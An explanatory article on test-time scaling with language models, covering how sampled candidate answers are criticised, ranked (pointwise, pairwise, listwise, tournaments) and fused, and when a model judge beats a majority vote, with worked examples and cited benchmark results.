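# Language models as critics, rankers and fusers of candidate answers

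## Sampling several answers and choosing or combining them

If a large language model is asked the same question eight times, it will usually write eight different texts, which may end in two or three different final answers. Developers use this variation by drawing several answers, then making further model calls to criticise them, rank them, or merge them into a new one. These methods don't change the model and only use more computation when it answers, so researchers call them "test-time" or "inference-time" scaling.

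### Why the samples differ

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A token with score ℓ gets a probability proportional to exp(ℓ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The drawn token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next step, so one different word early in a solution can lead to a different method and a different result.

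Even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the top token, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to server load. Computers round when they add, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and the number of requests a server processes together changes the order of the additions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, after which the rest of the reasoning diverges. To get varied answers deliberately, developers sample at a positive temperature or ask several different models.

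Choosing between samples depends on the spread of their final answers. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) treats one model on one question as a probability distribution over answers. For example, the model might answer 42 with probability 70% and 105 with probability 30%, and the most likely answer may still be wrong.

### Five roles, one question

Suppose we ask a model for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The correct answer is $50, because $40 is 80% of it. We sample four answers, or candidates. A and B are both $48, the result of adding 20% of $40 back on. C is $50, and D is $32, the result of taking the discount off a second time. A majority vote, which selects the most common final answer without using a judge, incorrectly returns $48.

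Other model calls could do better with the same four texts. The table follows the question through them.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | On the shirt question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The question | One or more candidates | A, B, C and D |
| Critic | The question and the candidates | Written strengths and faults of each | A and B took 20% of the sale price instead of the original price |
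| Ranker | The question and the candidates, with the critic's notes if there are any | The candidates in order of quality | C, A, B, D, of which the first two go on |
| Fuser | The question and several candidates, with any notes | A new answer | $50, with C's working and an added check that $50 less $10 is $40 |
| Verifier | The question and one candidate | A verdict of correct or incorrect | The $50 answer passes |

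These definitions slightly modify those in *An Architecture Search Framework for Inference-Time Techniques* (Saad-Falcon, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Archon, a system that assembles such pipelines automatically. The same model can fill every role if it is given a different prompt for each. A verifier can also be an ordinary program, such as a proof checker. "Judge" is the general word for any language model that evaluates candidates, whether by scoring them, comparing pairs or ordering a list.

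Best-of-N, the simplest pipeline with a judge, samples N candidates and reports the one that a judge or other scorer ranks first. (Komiyama and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include majority voting.) How well best-of-N works depends on the scorer. Hariri and colleagues tested a crude scorer on contest mathematics, ranking candidates by the average probability the generator had given to their tokens. As the pool grew from one candidate to 80, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 65.8%, even though the larger pools contained a correct answer far more often.

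### How often the pool holds a right answer

Suppose a model answers a given question correctly with probability p, and the samples are independent. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The average of this over a benchmark is the expected coverage, the share of questions on which at least one candidate is correct. Papers also call it pass@N. No real selector can score higher than coverage, because it is the score of an oracle selector, which has access to every candidate's true quality and always picks the best one.

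If p = 0.3 and N = 8, the chance that all eight samples fail is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so coverage is about 94%. If all the wrong samples agree with each other, as A and B did about the shirt, the correct answer wins the vote when five or more samples have it, which happens 5.8% of the time. It also wins half of the four-to-four ties, which come up 13.6% of the time. A majority vote is therefore right only about 13% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. Drawing more samples makes this worse, because with enough of them the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, even if it is wrong.

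If every wrong sample gives a different answer, two correct samples are enough to win, and the same vote is right about 77% of the time, with p and coverage unchanged. Real errors lie somewhere between the extremes. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on 2,450 medical questions of 39.9% for a single answer and 41.1% for a majority vote of five, so voting added very little there.

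Judges and fusers try to close the gap between majority-vote accuracy and coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample), and that gap is often large. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. With a small Llama 3 model on 128 competition problems, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, while majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) improved at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. More recent models leave a smaller but still substantial gap. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 samples per problem on 186 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests, using four model configurations. Coverage ran from 73% to 95%, and the better of two practical selectors fell 8 to 16 points short of it. On the same medical questions, Ji and colleagues found that oracle selection, which picks a correct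 initial answer whenever there is one, would have scored 13 to 14 points higher than the answers their multi-answer systems reported. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), repeated submission raised frontier models' scores on all five benchmarks of the main suite, though the value of parallel samples depended strongly on the task and the budget.

The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct, holds for one question at a time. It can mislead when p is an average over many questions, because p varies enormously between them, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If p is 0.6 on half the questions and zero on the rest, its average is 0.3. With that average, the formula gives 94% coverage for eight samples, but the actual coverage is 50%. Evaluators therefore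 estimate coverage for each question and average the results. If c of the N samples drawn for a question are correct, a random subset of k samples contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The other problem is lucky guessing. A program that guesses at random among four options reaches 90% coverage in eight tries. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Keep Guessing?* that part of the reported growth in coverage comes from lucky guesses, since the answers on standard benchmarks cluster on a fairly small set of common values. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, one configuration in Hariri and colleagues' study averaged 45% per response and had at least one correct response in 80 on 82% of questions. Some of that 37-point difference probably comes from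 lucky guesses, which a judge with no knowledge of the subject could not pick out.

### Is recognising easier than producing?

All these methods assume that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Without this gap, a ranker's choice is just another guess. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual argument for it, that a generator has to find one text among a vast number that meets every requirement at once, while a judge only has to assess the text in front of it. If an exact check exists, one can generate answers until one passes, but selecting by an approximate judgement raises the expected quality of the output without guaranteeing a good answer.

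The gap between verifying an answer and generating one also has different causes in different tasks. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational gaps (a filled Sudoku grid is quick to check), aesthetic gaps (people recognise great prose that they could never write) and factual gaps (a name is easier to recognise than to recall). To test the factual kind, the researchers fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. During training, they asked each model to supply the answer and to tell true statements from false ones. In every model family, the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them, and with more training generation mostly caught up. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could do neither task when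 coverage in the training data was thin, and both when it was dense. So having a model judge its own factual answers should help mainly with facts it has half learned.

They found that when further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Such a model, used as a ranker, would have little basis for choosing between a current answer and an outdated one.

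Anyone who builds such a pipeline therefore has to measure the gap for their own task and models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) offers an easy way to do this. It defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Resampling until the verifier accepts a solution would raise accuracy by that much in the long run. The verifier's own accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure, because a verifier that accepts everything from a generator that is right 90% of the time is 90% accurate but adds nothing.

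Across 37 open models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking answers on logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of factual or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own work. Checking helped in some settings and barely helped in others, and a verifier's accuracy did little to predict how much it would help.

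### Selection and fusion

Selection returns one of the existing candidates. If all four samples had given the same wrong price for the shirt, $48, no ranker could have returned the correct one. Fusion writes a new text, so a fuser might correct the shared mistake, or combine the right set-up from one candidate with the right arithmetic from another. Its answer can therefore be better than that of an oracle selector, which always picks the best candidate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that pipelines combining critique, verification and fusion produced answers better than the best single candidate in the pool. However, a fuser can also write a wrong answer when every candidate is right, which a selector cannot do.

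Some systems let the judge decide whether to choose one answer or combine several. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes an entry to a biomedical question-answering competition in which a model reads all the candidates alongside the retrieved evidence, then either picks the best or writes a better one from several. Its designers had previously used majority voting, but they wanted a judge that could penalise claims the evidence did not support. They also expected different models to bring out different parts of the evidence. Fusion clearly suits paragraph-length answers like these more than yes-or-no answers, which contain much less to merge.

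Choosing among candidate answers is an older idea than combining them. Translation systems were reranking lists of candidate translations in the early 2000s. In 2004 Kumar and Byrne chose translations by minimum-Bayes-risk decoding, which picks the candidate that agrees best, on average, with the others. Summarisation researchers later trained models to rerank candidate summaries, and in 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to choose among sampled solutions to school mathematics problems. Majority voting over a language model's sampled answers, called "self-consistency", followed. Hariri and colleagues show that it is minimum-Bayes-risk decoding in its simplest form, with agreement counted as 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't. LLM-Blender joined a ranker to a fuser in 2023, Mixture-of-Agents stacked fusers in layers the next year, and Archon added critics and verifiers.

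### Answer keys and model graders

Results in this field come from two kinds of benchmark. One kind has an answer key, as in contest mathematics, multiple-choice tests and programming problems with a fixed set of tests. Each candidate is right or wrong, so p, coverage and oracle selection have exact meanings. The marker is sometimes a model, as when Ji and colleagues had one decide whether each candidate matched the reference answer for the open questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. This still counts as marking against a key because the model compares answers and does not rate their quality. However, a key usually covers only the final answer, so a candidate that reaches $50 through two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks.

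The other kind covers requests with no single right answer, such as drafting a letter. On MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, a strong language model grades the responses or compares them in pairs to produce a score or a win rate. Hariri and colleagues warn that the grader's prompt and the order in which it sees the responses can change the results. When a pipeline also contains a judge, the judge and the grader are both language models and may share biases. If both rate long answers more highly, a ranker that picks long answers will score well whether or not a human reader would agree. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that their ranker came within 2.7% of oracle selection on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. The oracle selection on those benchmarks also depends on a language model's judgments, so the figure measures how well one language model predicts another's judgments.

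## How a language model ranks candidate answers

A pipeline that fuses its best few candidates has to rank them, rather than just pick a winner as best-of-N does. A judge can score each candidate alone (pointwise ranking), compare candidates two at a time (pairwise ranking), or rank all of them in one prompt (listwise ranking).

### Three formats

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues wrote three nearly identical prompts, one each for pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. In all three, the judge must assess how accurately and completely a response follows the instruction, and disregard style. The judge scores a single response from 1 to 10 in the pointwise format, picks the better of two in the pairwise format, and picks the best of several in the listwise format.

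| Format | Input | Output | Calls for N candidates | Calls for eight | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The question and one candidate | A score | N | 8 | Many candidates get the same score |
| Pairwise | The question and two candidates | A preference, sometimes with a margin | N(N − 1)/2 for all pairs, or double that in both orders | 28 or 56 | Cost, and verdicts that change with the order |
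| Listwise | The question and all candidates | The best candidate, or a full order | 1 | 1 | One response has to tell all the candidates apart |

Pointwise scoring takes little compute and the calls can run in parallel, but the judge has no other candidate for comparison. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a programming problem with 16 candidates, four of them correct. Scoring its own programs one by one, a small Qwen3 model gave full marks to 12 of the 16, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. When the same model compared the programs in pairs, it chose a correct, faster one. Ties are common even on a wider scale. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a judge giving whole-number scores produced ties 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line.

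A judge model's probabilities for each possible score can break ties between candidates. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a score of 8 and 40% on 9 for one candidate, and 90% on 8 and 10% on 9 for another. Ordinary scoring uses the most likely score, so both get an 8. Their expected scores differ, because the first is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4 and the second is 8.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, using 20 score tokens instead of one raised the share of pairs in which the correct attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%.

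Kwok and colleagues' prompt is partly pairwise, because it shows the judge two attempts and asks for a score for each. *MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of responses in 47 languages, isolates the effect of showing two responses together. Its judges graded on a detailed five-point rubric, and showing them two responses worked much better than showing them one, even when the single-response prompt included three graded examples. A second candidate therefore helps as a reference point even when the judge still gives scores.

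### PairRanker

PairRanker, the ranking component of LLM-Blender, is a small model trained only to compare candidate answers. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-BLENDER* that the outputs of good models often differ by only a few words, and that a scorer that rates one output at a time can miss these differences. They built PairRanker on DeBERTa, a 400-million-parameter encoder that turns text into vectors but does not generate text.

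The input is a single sequence holding the question x, candidate yᵢ and candidate yⱼ, with a marker in front of each. Because the encoder processes all three together, its vector for one candidate can depend on how that candidate differs from the other. The ranker joins the question's vector to each candidate's vector and passes each result through a small network, which outputs a score. If the two scores are sⁱ and sʲ, then

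sᵢⱼ = sⁱ − sʲ

is the ranker's confidence that yᵢ is better than yⱼ. A candidate has no fixed score here, since sⁱ can change when its opponent does.

Training requires a reference answer for each question and an automatic metric of how close a candidate comes to it. Jiang and colleagues used BARTScore, which has a language model estimate how probable one text is given another. The label z is 1 for the closer candidate and 0 for the other, and the loss as printed is

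L = −zᵢ log σ(sⁱ) − zⱼ log σ(sʲ), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

As written, the loss only rewards a high score for the better candidate, so a ranker could minimise it by scoring everything highly. The paper's appendix calls the loss binary cross-entropy, which also includes the term −(1 − z) log(1 − σ(s)) for each candidate. This term pushes the worse candidate's score down. Five random pairs per question were enough for training. The researchers shuffled the order within each pair so that the ranker would learn to rank the two candidates the same way in either order.

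Once trained, the ranker needs no reference answer. It scores every ordered pair and puts the results in a matrix, with sᵢⱼ in row i and column j. For 11 candidates that takes 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons. Here is an invented matrix for three candidates, X, Y and Z:

| First candidate | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Y | −0.3 | – | 3.0 |
| Z | 0.1 | −2.6 | – |

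X beats Y in both orders, and Y easily beats Z in both. Between X and Z, the ranker prefers whichever comes first. Jiang and colleagues give three rules for choosing an answer from a matrix of such pairwise comparisons.

MaxLogits takes the sum of a candidate's row and subtracts the sum of its column:

- X: (0.5 + 0.2) − (−0.3 + 0.1) = 0.9
- Y: (−0.3 + 3.0) − (0.5 − 2.6) = 4.8
- Z: (0.1 − 2.6) − (0.2 + 3.0) = −5.7

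The order is Y, X, Z. MaxWins counts each candidate's wins, regardless of margin. A win is a positive entry in the candidate's row or a negative entry in its column. X has three wins, Y has two and Z has one, so X comes first.

The third rule makes a single pass through the candidates, like one pass of a bubble sort. It shuffles them, takes the first as the current best, and compares the current best with each of the others in turn, keeping the winner. The encoder runs on each pair in both orders. X remains the current best after the comparison with Y, because 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8 is positive, and after the comparison with Z, because 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 is also positive. For 11 candidates, the pass needs only 10 comparisons, or 20 runs of the encoder.

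MaxLogits picks Y even though Y lost to X both times, because Y beat the weak candidate by so much. It was the best rule overall in the researchers' tests, and they made it the default, but the differences were small. On news summaries, MaxLogits raised a standard word-overlap score by 6.35%, compared with 6.13% for the other two rules. On a sentence-writing task, the single pass did best on one of the two metrics. The single pass takes less compute and is probably good enough for most purposes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a version of it for best-of-N selection.

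### Ranking results on MixInstruct

To test the ranker, Jiang and colleagues assembled MixInstruct, a dataset of 110,000 instructions from four public collections, with answers from 11 open models of the time. They set aside 5,000 instructions for testing. For each test instruction, ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs of answers, and the number of wins determined the reference ranking. Vicuna came first more often than any other model, but on only 21% of the instructions, so there was a lot to gain from choosing an answer separately for each one.

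PairRanker's pick had an average rank of 3.20, compared with 3.90 for OpenAssistant, the best single model, and 6.14 for a random choice. Two earlier rankers that score candidates separately, SimCLS and SummaReranker, reached 3.50 and 3.66. PairRanker's ordering had a correlation of about 0.47 with ChatGPT's, compared with 0.40 for SimCLS and 0.41 for SummaReranker. Always picking the answer with the highest BARTScore, the metric PairRanker learned from, gave a worse average rank of 3.69, even though BARTScore requires the reference answer.

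PairRanker does less well in head-to-head comparisons. Its picks matched or beat Vicuna's answer on 54.8% of questions, while OpenAssistant alone did so on 62.8%. The picks were among the top three answers 65% of the time, compared with 52% for OpenAssistant and 53% for Vicuna. The ranker's advantage seems to come more from avoiding poor answers than from beating a strong model's good ones. Avoiding poor answers is still useful in LLM-Blender, which passes the ranker's top three to a fuser. ChatGPT supplied the reference order, so the earlier caution about model graders applies to all these figures.

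### Judges that reason and run code

PairRanker outputs its scores directly. More recent judges are often generative models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a judge to reason about two answers before choosing one. The judge can use more computation on a difficult pair by repeating the comparison several times and taking the majority verdict.

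Written reasoning does not help much with a task that language models do badly, such as counting letters. Xu and colleagues' judge, TIR-Judge, can write and run Python code. In one of their examples, the user asks for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and containing at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 Os in response A and 60 in response B, and found lower-case letters in B, so the judge chose A. An ordinary Qwen3-8B model, which tried to count by reading, got 23 and 20, concluded that both responses failed, and then preferred B for having more Os.

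The researchers trained TIR-Judge by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and using about 26,000 examples in all three formats. A wrong verdict earns a reward of 0. A right verdict earns 1 if the output follows the required format and any code runs without errors within three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. On requests about safety or general helpfulness, the format condition also requires the judge not to run code.

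The tool helped little without this training. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers with known correctness, the untrained 8B model's pairwise accuracy was 65.5% without code and 65.7% with it, and its pointwise accuracy fell from 61.1% to 56.7%. The version of TIR-Judge trained without a stronger model's examples reached 75.7% pairwise and 70.3% pointwise. To separate the tool's effect from the training's, Xu and colleagues also trained a text-only judge on the same data. It was worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly better on chat and safety.

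### Both orders, and tournaments

In the invented matrix, X and Z each won when they came first. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the computation (*Knockout LLM Assessment*, 2025). If the verdicts conflict, *Open Rubric System* (2026) declares a tie, PairRanker's single pass follows the verdict with the larger margin, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) assigns the preference at random. Randomising the order and judging each pair once, as *OpenDeepThink* (2026) does, avoids the extra computation, but the bias then cancels only on average.

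Comparing every pair requires too many model calls as the number of candidates grows, so many systems use a tournament instead. In a knockout tournament, candidates are compared in pairs and the winners advance until one remains, which takes N − 1 comparisons for N candidates. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a version that pairs only candidates with different final answers, which saves calls to the judge.

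A round-robin compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the winner is good if the judge gets every match between a good and a bad candidate right. If there are B bad candidates, each good one beats all of them and has at least B wins, while a bad one can beat only the other bad ones and has at most B − 1. The result doesn't depend on how the judge decides between two good candidates or two bad ones.

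If the judge makes no mistakes, a knockout is as safe as a round-robin, because a good candidate can lose only to another good one. The extra matches of a round-robin are therefore worth running only when the judge makes mistakes. Guan and Du measured how much the extra matches help on 300 chess problems, in which GPT-5.2 had to complete a move with a legal destination square. Five GPT-5 mini judges, each with its own criterion, voted on every match among eight candidates.

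| Tournament | Matches for eight candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss (each round pairs candidates with similar records) | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination (a candidate leaves after two losses) | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Oracle selection | – | 80.0% |

The judges picked the correct candidate in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If only one of the eight candidates is correct, it has to win three such matches in a row to win a knockout tournament. If the matches are independent, the chance of that is 0.879³, or about 68%. In a round-robin, the same candidate can lose once and still finish first.

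A knockout also doesn't reliably identify the second-best candidate, which may meet the best one in the first round. This is a problem when a fuser needs the top few. *WATERFALL* (2026), a system that evolves reward formulas for training, compared the cost and resulting top three of three formats. A Swiss tournament cost $8.48 in judge calls and, at the later of two checkpoints, gave the same top three as a $15.40 round-robin. The king-of-the-hill format, in which a reigning candidate meets one challenger after another, cost $2.97 but was less reliable.

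Other designs choose the pairs more carefully. Sixteen candidates form 120 possible pairs, but Singh and colleagues used only 48 comparisons. They first included every candidate in a few comparisons, then paired candidates with close scores. They also gave more weight to a win when the two ratings were far apart. On a set of programming problems, this reached 76.3% accuracy, against 72.5% for the same number of random pairings. Kwok and colleagues first arranged the N candidates in a random ring and compared neighbours, so that each candidate appeared first in one comparison and second in another. They then compared the k leaders with every other candidate, which brought the total to N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 candidates and three leaders, that is 74 comparisons, instead of 190 for all pairs.

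When candidates face different opponents, counting wins underrates those that face stronger ones. *OpenDeepThink* compares each candidate with four random others and fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which candidate i has a strength θᵢ and beats j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))). The fit finds the strengths that best explain the results, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more.

### The formats on the same candidates

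Xu and colleagues ran TIR-Judge in all three formats on the same sets of answers. The table combines their counts across the models that generated the answers: four for the AIME mathematics contests, three for the programming benchmark BigCodeBench and two for the instruction-following benchmark IFEval.

| Judge and benchmark | Single answer | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
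| 8B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 44.6% | 52.1% | 61.7% | 57.5% |
| 8B, BigCodeBench | 32.3% | 40.8% | 42.8% | 39.9% |
| 8B, IFEval | 80.5% | 82.9% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| 4B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 44.6% | 51.7% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| 4B, BigCodeBench | 32.3% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| 4B, IFEval | 80.5% | 83.6% | 87.2% | 86.9% |

Pairwise judging came first in five of the six rows, and pointwise scoring narrowly came first in the other. The researchers ran both the pairwise and the listwise judge as knockout tournaments, so the listwise column does not show how well a single listwise call would perform.

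Pairwise judging takes more model calls than pointwise scoring, so a fair test should also give both methods the same number of calls. Singh and colleagues set the total at 64, including the calls that generated the candidates. On programming problems, a small Qwen3 model reached about 33% with pointwise scoring and 45% with pairwise judging. Pairwise judging also did better on real software bugs, where Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight of its own patches without running them. The chosen patch fixed the bug in 28.3% of cases with pointwise scoring and 33.3% with pairwise judging, compared with 26.3% for the first patch.

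The judge's instructions can matter more than whether it judges candidates in pairs or one at a time. Guan and Du compared their tournament with a pointwise method in which the same judges, using the same criteria, approve or reject each candidate. On AIME problems answered by GPT-5.2, the tournament scored 82.7% and the pointwise method 78.0%. A generic tournament, whose judges were asked only which solution was better, scored 69.3% even with five votes per match. Across two generators and five tasks, the pointwise method beat the generic tournament in nine of ten cases. Some of the gains from pairwise judging are also smaller than the variation from redrawing the bracket. On another mathematics contest, Guan and Du's tournament beat the pointwise method by 3.2 points, but its score varied by 4.3 points when the bracket was redrawn five times.

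The quality of the judge can matter more than the prompt format or the amount of text the judge writes. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter agent propose eight possible next actions at each step of a command-line task, and a judge chose one. Without a judge, the agent completed 50.0% of its runs. When the agent judged its own proposals, it completed 51.0% with a listwise prompt, slightly more with pointwise scores, and 54.8% with pairwise comparisons. The pairwise judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run, roughly 200 times as many as the listwise one. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, a single listwise call per step raised the completion rate to 68.0%.

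## When a model's choice beats a majority vote

Most of the comparisons so far have been between a judge and a single answer or another judge. Majority voting is a harder baseline, because it also improves on a single answer and needs no judge. Ji and colleagues tested judging and voting on the same candidates. They drew 81,390 pools of eight candidates for 16,278 multiple-choice questions, had a judge rank each pool once, and applied several selection rules to the stored rankings. The candidates stayed fixed, so any difference in accuracy came from the rule.

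About three quarters of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. The rest covered graduate-level science (GPQA), medicine (MedXpertQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the candidates and, in a separate call, ranked them. When ranking, it read the eight rationales in shuffled order, without the option each candidate had picked. Because the same model wrote every candidate, language models' tendency to prefer their own text could not favour one candidate over another.

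| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| The judge's first choice | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.8% to 71.0% |

The judge's first choice beat the majority vote on all five benchmarks, by margins from 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro to 10.6 on MuSR. When the researchers shuffled the judge's order, accuracy fell back to 42.5%.

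The gap between the first two rows is unusually large. Each generation prompt asked the model to consider a different option, which probably spread out the wrong answers and so made the majority vote more accurate.

### Weighting votes by rank

An ordinary vote counts every candidate once. Ji and colleagues instead gave the candidate at rank i a weight of

(k − i)^t,

where k is the size of the pool and t controls how much the judge's order matters. They number ranks from zero, so the first of eight candidates has weight 8^t and the last has weight 1. The rule adds up the weights behind each answer and reports the answer with the highest total.

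With t = 2, the weights from first to last rank are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose three candidates are correct and the other five share one wrong answer. A majority vote returns the wrong answer, five to three. If the judge ranks the three correct candidates first, their weights total 64 + 49 + 36 = 149, against 55 for the wrong answer, so the correct answer wins.

Simply taking the judge's first choice would have worked there too. The weighted vote does better when the judge gets the top place wrong. Suppose it ranks one of the wrong candidates first, then the three correct ones, then the other four wrong ones:

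| t | Total for the correct answer | Total for the wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | Wrong |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| 2 | 110 | 94 | Correct |
| 3 | 684 | 612 | Correct |
| 4 | 4,322 | 4,450 | Wrong |
| 5 | 27,708 | 34,068 | Wrong |

At t = 0 every weight is 1, so the rule is a majority vote. At t = 5 the first candidate's weight (32,768) exceeds the other seven combined (29,008), so the judge's first choice always wins. Both extremes fail on this pool, but the settings in between can succeed because they use both the vote and the ranking.

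Overall accuracy barely changed between t = 2 and t = 4, though the best setting differed between benchmarks and models. At t = 4, the judge's first choice is overruled only if the candidates ranked second, third and fourth all agree on another answer. Overruling the judge only in such cases produced almost all of the improvement over its first choice.

### When the judge helps

Ji and colleagues had generated at least 16 candidate answers for each question, and they also grouped the questions by the share of all these candidates that were correct.

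| Share of candidates that are correct | Judge's first choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
| Above 62.5% but below 100% | −3.2 points |

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two effects of replacing the vote's answer: a rescue changes a wrong answer to a right one, and a regression changes a right answer to a wrong one. With R rescues and D regressions on N questions, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. If the vote is right on 90 of 100 questions, a judge can make at most ten rescues but up to 90 regressions. If the vote is right on only ten, even a mediocre judge poses little risk, because it can cause at most ten regressions.

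A trained verifier and a majority vote can have similar accuracy overall but differ much more when results are split by whether most candidates are correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using only problems whose samples included both right and wrong answers. The verifier chose correctly 76.5% of the time and the vote 75.4%. The verifier did better when correct candidates were in the minority (38.3% to 19.3%), and the vote did better when they were in the majority (99.7% to 92.7%).

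To correct a wrong vote, a model also needs a correct candidate to choose, and often there isn't one. Ma and Zhang drew 16 responses from each of three open models on 150 contest problems. When the vote was wrong, the 16 responses included the right answer only 43% of the time. They also had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, choose among the five leading answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test problems but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development problems, so even a stronger judge does not reliably improve accuracy.

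A judge's advantage over voting also depends on the number of candidates. With two candidates, Ji and colleagues' judge beat the vote by 13.5 points. Voting doesn't help at that size, because two candidates either agree or tie. The lead shrank as the pools grew, and with 16 candidates the vote was 0.3 points ahead, well within the margin of error. The cost of judging per 1,000 extra correct answers rose from $0.10 with two candidates to $6.28 with 14.

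With 16 candidates, the judge still beat the majority vote by 20.8 points in pools where some candidates were correct but fewer than a quarter were. The vote led by 8.2 points in pools with a larger correct share, and the two effects cancelled out. A vote weighted by the judge's rankings might keep some of both advantages, but the comparison of pool sizes tested only the judge's first choice.

Voting also doesn't always catch up as the pool grows. Brown and colleagues showed this with a small Llama 3 model, and Li and Li found the same in *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition problems, where the vote's accuracy stayed near 60% from 16 samples to 1,024.

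The biggest gain over majority voting in Ji and colleagues' study came when the generator, Mimo v2.5, had its reasoning turned off. Voting over 16 candidates scored only 20.3%, while DeepSeek's first choice from the same pools scored 57.7%. With Mimo's reasoning turned on, the figures were 61.8% and 64.8%. The prompts pushed each sample towards a different option, which may have affected Mimo more when it wasn't reasoning, so I expect a smaller gap with ordinary prompts.

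A judge that is stronger than the generator can also answer the question itself. Ma and Zhang tested something close to this, letting eight answers from a stronger model overrule a weaker model's vote if at least five of them agreed on a different answer. The weaker model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. A plain vote over the same eight answers scored 84.0%, so including the weaker model's 16 responses did not improve accuracy.

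### Hard questions are also hard to judge

Ji and colleagues measured the ranking itself by calculating how often the judge placed a correct candidate above a wrong one from the same pool. A random order would score 50%. On questions with the smallest share of correct candidates, the judge scored below 50%, so it tended to prefer wrong answers. Its score rose steeply as correct candidates became more common, and was halfway from 50% to its ceiling when 14.7% of candidates were correct.

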